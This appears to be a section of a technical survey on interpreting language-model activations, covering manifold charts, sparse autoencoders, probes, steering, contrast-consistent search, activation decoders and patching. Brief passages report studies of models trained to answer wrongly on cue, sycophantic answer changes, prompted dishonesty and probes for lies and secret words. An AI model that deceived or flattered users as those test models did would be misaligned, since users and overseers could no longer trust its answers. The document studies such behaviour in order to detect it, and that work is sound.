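Researchers usually average the activations for each day and draw a smooth curve through the seven averages. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between the averages mean anything. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different times. If the angle around the curve tracked time through the week, half a day should move the activation by about 26 degrees. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts.

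They then asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance either way along a direction based on the difference between late and early times shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but mostly outside the plane of the circle.

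Ordinary text did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that ended in a weekday, replaced that day with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The centred activations formed seven clusters with a typical spread of 0.23 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

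For weekdays, then, a read-out with seven possible outputs seems to be enough, and there is little evidence that values of a chart's coordinate between those for the days mean anything. The result may not extend to colour or temperature, whose values vary continuously.

### Many local Gaussians

A mixture of factor analysers builds linear charts without labels. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this older statistical method to language models. It describes an activation z in region i as

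z = μᵢ + Wᵢv + noise,

where μᵢ is the centre of the region, v contains a few independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the columns of Wᵢ are the directions in which activations vary there. The noise is Gaussian and independent across the coordinates of z. Each region is thus a flattened Gaussian cloud, and training adjusts the centres, directions, noise and sizes of the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

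To read an activation, we use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that it came from each region. Within a region, the best estimate of v is a linear function of z − μᵢ. Seven regions could cover the circle, each spanning one arc and using a single coordinate along the tangent.

The coordinates in v are Gaussian, so they can be rotated or reflected like the Gaussian factors discussed earlier. The data therefore determine the flat patch but not its axes. In the circle example, the coordinate could run forwards in time in one region and backwards in the next.

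Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region had ten coordinates. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others a single word, such as "National" in different contexts. Larger concepts often spanned several regions. For 670 regions, they used a language model to judge whether the three nearest regions shared the original region's theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%.

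They also tested which part of an activation determines a fact, by replacing that part with its value from another input and checking the model's answer. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma-2-2B, in percent. The last column is for distributed alignment search, which uses labels to search for the best subspace, whereas the other methods use labels only to select among components they have already learned.

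| What the replacement should change | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Mixture, centres only | Alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of the right answer in a list | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

Knowing the region was enough for the three geographical facts. The position of the right answer depended on the coordinates within regions, since accuracy fell by half without them. The table also shows that, with labels, a single well-chosen subspace usually did better than the mixture.

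### Joining charts

Shafran and colleagues connect regions whose centres are close together. This shows which regions may be neighbours, but not how their coordinates correspond. To calculate the correspondence, we convert coordinates in one region's chart into a point in activation space, then compute that point's coordinates in the other region's chart. We can do this because both charts describe the same activations.

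The conversion is least accurate at the borders, where each flat patch is furthest from the curve. For example, seven tangent lines can approximate a unit circle that represents seven days, with the coordinate on each line increasing over time. A point on the border between two arcs has the coordinate 0.43 in the earlier chart and −0.43 in the later one. Converting 0.43 to the later chart gives −0.51 instead, an error of about two hours.

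A small movement across the border also changes the coordinate abruptly, so any analysis that compares coordinates but ignores the region will treat two similar activations as very different. Adding a suitable constant to each chart's coordinate removes the jump at a border. But the constants add up to a full turn after seven borders, so a jump remains somewhere, as follows from the argument about continuous read-outs.

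### How sparse autoencoders cover a manifold

An SAE also uses flat patches. While the same atoms stay active, its reconstruction lies in the flat space they span, and the patch changes when the active atoms change. Nelson and colleagues note that the data must sample the manifold densely enough to determine each patch.

A single atom is not a chart of the circle, because it gives no coordinate along the curve. If an SAE had one atom for each weekday and could use only one at a time, each patch would be a ray from the centre. Points on the circle halfway between two days would be 0.43 from the nearest ray, more than four times the error of the seven-chord approximation. With two neighbouring atoms active, the reconstruction can be exact, because the two atoms span the plane.

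Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs the whole manifold. The group has no more atoms than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions. Two perpendicular atoms would capture the circle if their coefficients could be negative.
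- In shattering, different atoms are active on nearly separate parts of the manifold.
- In dilution, many atoms with overlapping ranges are active, and no small group accounts for the whole.

They prove that capture is possible under a condition on the coherence of the atoms, but the proof assumes an ideal sparse decoder in place of the trained encoder. To see what training does, they mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 atoms on the result. Capture was best when the SAE used about four atoms per input. The SAE shattered the shapes when it used fewer atoms and diluted them when it used many more.

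Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as temperature, colour and weekday, they selected the most useful atoms one at a time and measured how well the selected atoms reconstructed each concept's manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of atoms that capture would require, so they classify these SAEs as diluted.

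The atoms for years show that a patch can consist of separate pieces. Most SAEs had atoms for the last digit, each active for every tenth year, and other atoms for the decade. A year such as 1974 can then activate one atom for the 4 and another for the 1970s. Ten atoms of each kind could together distinguish 100 years, but the atom for the 4 would also be active for 1964 and 1984, so someone who inspected it alone would not discover a timeline.

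This freedom in choosing patches may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest. For example, rotating all seven chords around a circle by the same angle leaves the error unchanged.

To find the atoms that belong to one manifold, Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures of similarity. Engels and colleagues had used the cosine similarity between atoms, but this can miss a group that captures a manifold, because its atoms may be perpendicular. It can also miss atoms that cover distant parts of the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead record only whether each atom is active, with sᵢ = 1 if it is and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model from physics:

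p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each atom is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two atoms tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, after allowing for all the other atoms. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two atoms belong to the same manifold, since atoms that capture a manifold are active together and atoms that shatter it are active on different inputs.

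In a test on nine atoms from three known manifolds, these couplings and the probability that one atom is active given that another is separated the manifolds most clearly. Cosine similarity did not separate them. On a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unknown group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues call the method unreliable, because many atoms respond to more than one concept. The couplings also show only which patches belong together, so we still have to work out their order and how their coordinates correspond.

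When an activation crosses from one patch to the next, the code of a ReLU SAE changes continuously, because an atom's coefficient rises gradually from zero. But in a TopK SAE, an atom can replace another whose coefficient was well above zero, so the code can jump even if the activation has barely changed.

### Probing for a curve with labels

If we know the concept's value for each input, we can fit the curve directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that an activation is a sum φ(c) + η, where φ(c) lies on the concept's manifold and η depends on everything else in the input. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict c. Modell's probe also searches for the functions of c that are easiest to predict. It looks for a function f and weights w and b that minimise the average of

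(f(c) − w·z − b)²,

with f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A regression of the activations on these functions then gives the directions that make up φ.

This helps, for example, when the concept is an angle θ on a circle. If θ is uniform between −180 and 180 degrees, the best linear prediction of θ from cos θ and sin θ explains only 61% of its variance, even without noise. Modell's probe would instead select cos θ and sin θ, which linear read-outs predict perfectly, and could recover the whole circle from them.

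Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using the names and release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, and the names and coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. The activations linearly represented many functions besides the dates and coordinates themselves. After a rotation to make these functions easier to interpret, some picked out single decades and others single states. Adding vectors that follow the fitted curve for time also influenced which release year the model gave.

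The method assumes that c is independent of everything that affects η, so confounding can distort the fitted curve just as it distorts an ordinary probe.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a set of local linear probes instead of one global fit. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, from which the model inferred the mean and spread. The activations for different means formed a smooth curve. A linear classifier with one set of weights for each of nine means, from 300 to 700, was 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last. Interpolating between the weights for 300 and 400 approximated the weights for 350. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked progressively worse on pairs further along the curve, as one would expect of a local chart.

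### Steering along the curve

Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from the activation of any day. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight-line steering with steering along a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order, whereas steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

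They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances along the two curves. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 when they used straight-line distances between activations instead. Some of this agreement is expected, because distances along any two loops that pass through the days in the same order and at similar intervals are highly correlated.

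Sarfati and colleagues found a similar advantage for curves. When they steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions became much too spread out by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value.

Gupta and colleagues dispute what the smooth changes for weekdays show. At layer 28, close to the output, an activation between two days may simply produce a mixture of two answers. When they steered at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. A curve can therefore be a good path for steering even if the model never uses the points between the days.

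### Curves that the model does not use

Finding a circle in a model's activations does not show that the model calculates with it. Engels and colleagues concluded from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to add days and months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It forms the sum around layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered 14 or 114, and never a month.

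This calculation still uses circles, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A chart of the month circle would correctly describe the input and the final answer but leave out the steps between them.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text on a curved manifold. The model's attention heads twist this manifold to estimate how much room is left before the line has to break.

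Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, looked for a similar mechanism in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by asking it for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but the model mainly uses a single direction that encodes each number's size. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second and adds it along a different direction. The two numbers then determine a point in a plane, where a straight line separates the cases in which the first is larger from those in which the second is.

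The model calculates locally rather than simply applying that line, even though the representation it uses is linear. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and some of them compare the numbers within those ranges. Six neurons in layer 15 then combine the results into a comparison that works for all values. Hindupur and colleagues showed that changing the activation along these directions is enough to change the answer, but not that the directions are necessary. The model might still compare numbers in another way without them.

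## Testing whether a recovered concept is the right one

A read-out can be right on every held-out example and still compute the wrong concept. Held-out examples usually come from the same distribution as the training data, and two read-outs that agree everywhere on that distribution's support can differ by any amount outside it.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, tense z₁ (1 for past, −1 for present) and sentiment z₂ (1 for praise, −1 for complaint). If all the praise in the data is in the past tense and all the complaints are in the present, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur. The read-outs z₁, z₂ and 11z₁ − 10z₂ then all return the tense on this data. But for a past-tense complaint, at (1, −1), they return 1, −1 and 21. The smallest weights that fit the data give (z₁ + z₂)/2, which returns 0 for the same complaint, so preferring small weights doesn't solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues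 mention the same limit on their theorem about sparse shifts, which is that training does not constrain the encoder outside the activation differences that concept changes can produce.

### Data in which the concepts come apart

To find out which concept a read-out computes, we need examples on which the candidate concepts differ. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports such a test on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. The researchers therefore tested it on Bob's prompts, using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. An area under the ROC curve near 1 would mean that the probe follows the correct answer, and a value near 0 would mean that it follows Bob's.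 The probes did not simply track the model's output, which suggests that the models represent the correct answer even when they are about to give a wrong one.

Probes for truth do not always pass such tests. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes scored above 0.95 on new statements of the same kind and transferred well between kinds, but they scored only about 0.55, close to guessing, on two other datasets. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements violated the user's expectations and counted as lies.

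The second dataset separates literal truth from what the user expects. Its labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe for literal truth should score near 0 on it, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations near 1. A score of 0.55 is close to neither value. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

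A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so the activations do contain the information despite the low scores. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct also deteriorated on new kinds of data, but probes trained on the new data still worked. Retraining therefore helps to distinguish missing information from a read-out that fits only its original data. It is hard to predict which changes will matter. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a change of register left a truth direction for medical questions largely intact, while moving from one set of exam questions to another could break it.

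Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all the differences in transfer by comparing the probes' weights. If v and w are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, they calculate

vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw).

This is a cosine similarity that ignores directions in which the data do not vary. For example, if the second coordinate is always zero, the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) give identical predictions. Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, but the formula gives 1. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, it requires a probe trained on the test dataset, and anyone who has the labels to train one could measure the transfer directly.

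### Contrast-consistent search

Labels for truth are unavailable when nobody knows the answers. In 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with a consistency requirement. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and subtracts the average activation of each group to remove the difference between the words "yes" and "no". It then trains a linear probe that returns a probability p⁺ for the first text and p⁻ for the second, by minimising the average of

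(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that returns one half for everything. The method's inventors argued that few features other than truth would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe returns h for the first text and 1 − h for the second. Its two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

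Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. If we replace both of a probe's probabilities with one minus their values for any set of questions, the first term becomes (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which is unchanged. A symmetrical version of the second term is also unchanged. We can therefore make the probe give any answers we like by choosing which questions to flip, without changing this version of the loss. They point out that the theorems do not show that a linear probe can compute these answers or that training would find such a probe.

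Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that training a probe can find the wrong feature. They used Chinchilla-70B to classify film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random initial weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that such a probe may only detect whether the last word of the text matches the word Alice used.

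"Banana" can affect CCS even though it occurs in both texts of a pair and CCS looks for a difference between them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that a feature shared by both texts can create other features that differ between them. For example, if answering "positive" moves the activation one way after "Banana" and the opposite way after "Shed", the difference within a pair depends on which word the prompt contained. The paper proposes grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately.

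Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, clarified why CCS often found truth anyway. They removed each term of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the second term, but between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, which was supposed to identify truth. They found that the second term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most, and that truth is often one of these directions in carefully constructed pairs. Their alternative method finds directions in which the sum of the two activations varies little relative to the activations themselves. It can be solved exactly, so the result no longer depends on the initial weights, but the data must still isolate a single contrast.

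In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy labelled questions and applied to hard ones. When the task was to pick out correct solutions to maths problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy if the prompt stated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. For most methods, extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense reduced it by less than two. On statements by politicians, almost every method followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked for correctness. Combining several probes helped in some cases, but no method was reliable.

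One can test an unsupervised method with little effort by adding a known distractor and scoring the read-out against both features. Passing this test rules out only that distractor. Unknown distractors are harder to rule out, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure may go unnoticed without labels.

### Decoders that answer from their own knowledge

Some recent read-outs are language models that take a target model's activations and a question about them, and produce a text answer. Since activations usually determine the target model's input text, such a decoder could reconstruct that text and then use what it learned in its own training to produce an answer. One control is to give the decoder the text instead of the activations.

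*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to questions about six kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. It tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an untrained decoder, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the decoder to answer questions about activations. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder, average accuracy was 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for LIT, and the same model scored 0.64 from the text alone. For Ministral-8B, the scores were 0.27 for Patchscopes, 0.61 for LIT and 0.68 from the text alone.

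They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact but did worse on the two about athletes. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well activations preserve the input.

A better test uses facts that the target model has learned and the decoder has not. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained only the target model on their biographies. Both methods then scored zero. When they instead trained only the decoder on the biographies, it answered between 12% and 50% of the questions correctly. A decoder that used only information from the target model should have scored zero, because the target had never learned the answers.

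The second result is stronger evidence that decoders supply their own answers, because the first could also mean that the facts are hard to read from these activations. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a logistic probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) also uses evaluation questions whose answers are absent from the input text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, built training questions on the same principle. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the text of the first. They also found that an oracle did better than a text-only baseline at one task, explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last activation and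 2.10 when given the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B itself scored with the full text.

Activation decoders can sometimes provide information beyond what is in the input, but their individual answers are unreliable. In a test where the target model had a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. A decoder's failure to mention a concept is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

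### Ablation and patching

None of these tests shows whether the network uses the concept. To test this, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces it with the value it has for another input. If copying the component for subject number from "The key" to "The keys" makes the model continue with "is" instead of "are", the change in that component was enough to change the verb in this context.

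A network can use a component even when ablating it has no effect. Suppose two coordinates both equal 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the network chooses a plural verb when their sum is positive. Setting either one alone to zero leaves every verb unchanged because the sum keeps its sign.

Like the gender neuron described earlier, a component that the network does not use can appear to matter when patched. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar construction by Makelov and colleagues, which we can reduce to two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects the verb but is zero on every real input. Patching the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a plural sentence at (1, 0) into a singular one at (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the verb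 changes through a route that the network never uses on its own.

No input produces the activation (0, 1), so the patch has moved the activation outside the support. Geiger and colleagues note that patching restricts the changed variables to values they take on real inputs. This is true here of the component along the diagonal, but its new value never occurs together with the rest of the singular sentence's activation. Ablation can more easily move an activation outside the support. If a coordinate is always 4 for present and 6 for past, setting it to zero or to the average of 5 gives it a value that it has for no sentence.

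Editing an activation through a sparse autoencoder can introduce another error. If we change the code from û to û′ and replace the activation with the new reconstruction, we also remove everything the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change, D(û′ − û), to the original activation. They also suggest comparing the result with edits of the same size in other directions and checking for unintended effects on the output. Even a well-controlled edit shows only that the edit has an effect. To show how the unedited model computes its answer, researchers must also test the later steps that supposedly depend on the concept.

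Ying and colleagues tested whether directions that detect truth in a model's activations can also steer its answers. They added directions from their probes to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the log odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the log odds by 0.05 on average, while the direction that worked for all kinds lowered them by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring without playing a causal role in the model's answers.

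There are other explanations. The effects are small, and the test questions were all factual, whereas the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The directions were also probe weights, which do not necessarily show how to change a concept. Schouten and Bloem show that probe and steering directions differ when another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the concept's.

### Tests with known factors

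With synthetic data, researchers choose the factors, so they can compare them directly with what a method recovers. If the method fails when the data meet its assumptions, the fault lies in the method or its training. Synthetic data can also show how much a result depends on an assumption. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, a sparse autoencoder designed to cover features of different frequencies recovered all 128 true features when its settings matched the data, but only 3.9% of them when they did not.

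Success on synthetic data does not show that a language model's activations have the same structure. For example, the isometry penalty and five-step encoder described earlier recovered almost identical codes in separate runs on synthetic data but not on Pythia's activations.

Planting a concept in a real model, as with the added words, the invented biographies and the secret word, provides a known answer while leaving most of the model unchanged. But a planted concept may be easier or harder to find than one the model learned from ordinary text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that "banana" at the end of a film review is unusually conspicuous, so they also tested opinions.

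### Measuring the faithfulness of an explanation

A concept-based explanation of a network's output is faithful if it reflects the network's computation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) examines methods that explain image classifiers by finding a few concept directions for each class, each with an importance score. Many earlier evaluations involve deleting the most important concepts and checking whether the classifier gets worse. Kumar and Ahuja reject this approach because a deletion may not remove the whole concept, may damage others, and may create activations outside the support, where the classifier's behaviour is unpredictable.

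Other evaluations try to reproduce the classifier's output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja tested these evaluations on explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation was the weights of the classifier's last layer. They then randomised its importance scores, and finally its concept directions too. The table shows the error in the predicted class probabilities, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the maximum.

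| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation from the concepts, and it rates the random explanation best. ICE's measure also rebuilds the activation, but it ignores the importance scores, so it cannot detect that they are wrong. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's value by its importance score and adds up the results for each class. It has no parameters to train, so it cannot make up for a bad explanation.

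They then used SURF to compare seven methods on a ResNet-50 classifier, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. Explanations from ICE predicted the same class as the network for 98.9% of images, but their probability error was 0.628. One reason for the large errors is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. Calculating all the probabilities then requires applying the concepts for "piano", for example, to pictures of elephants, which were not used to find those concepts.

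SURF works only for the last layer, where the network itself computes a weighted sum. An explanation can also have a low error without being informative. For example, the perfect explanation in the table is the classifier's own weights, which nobody has translated into recognisable concepts.
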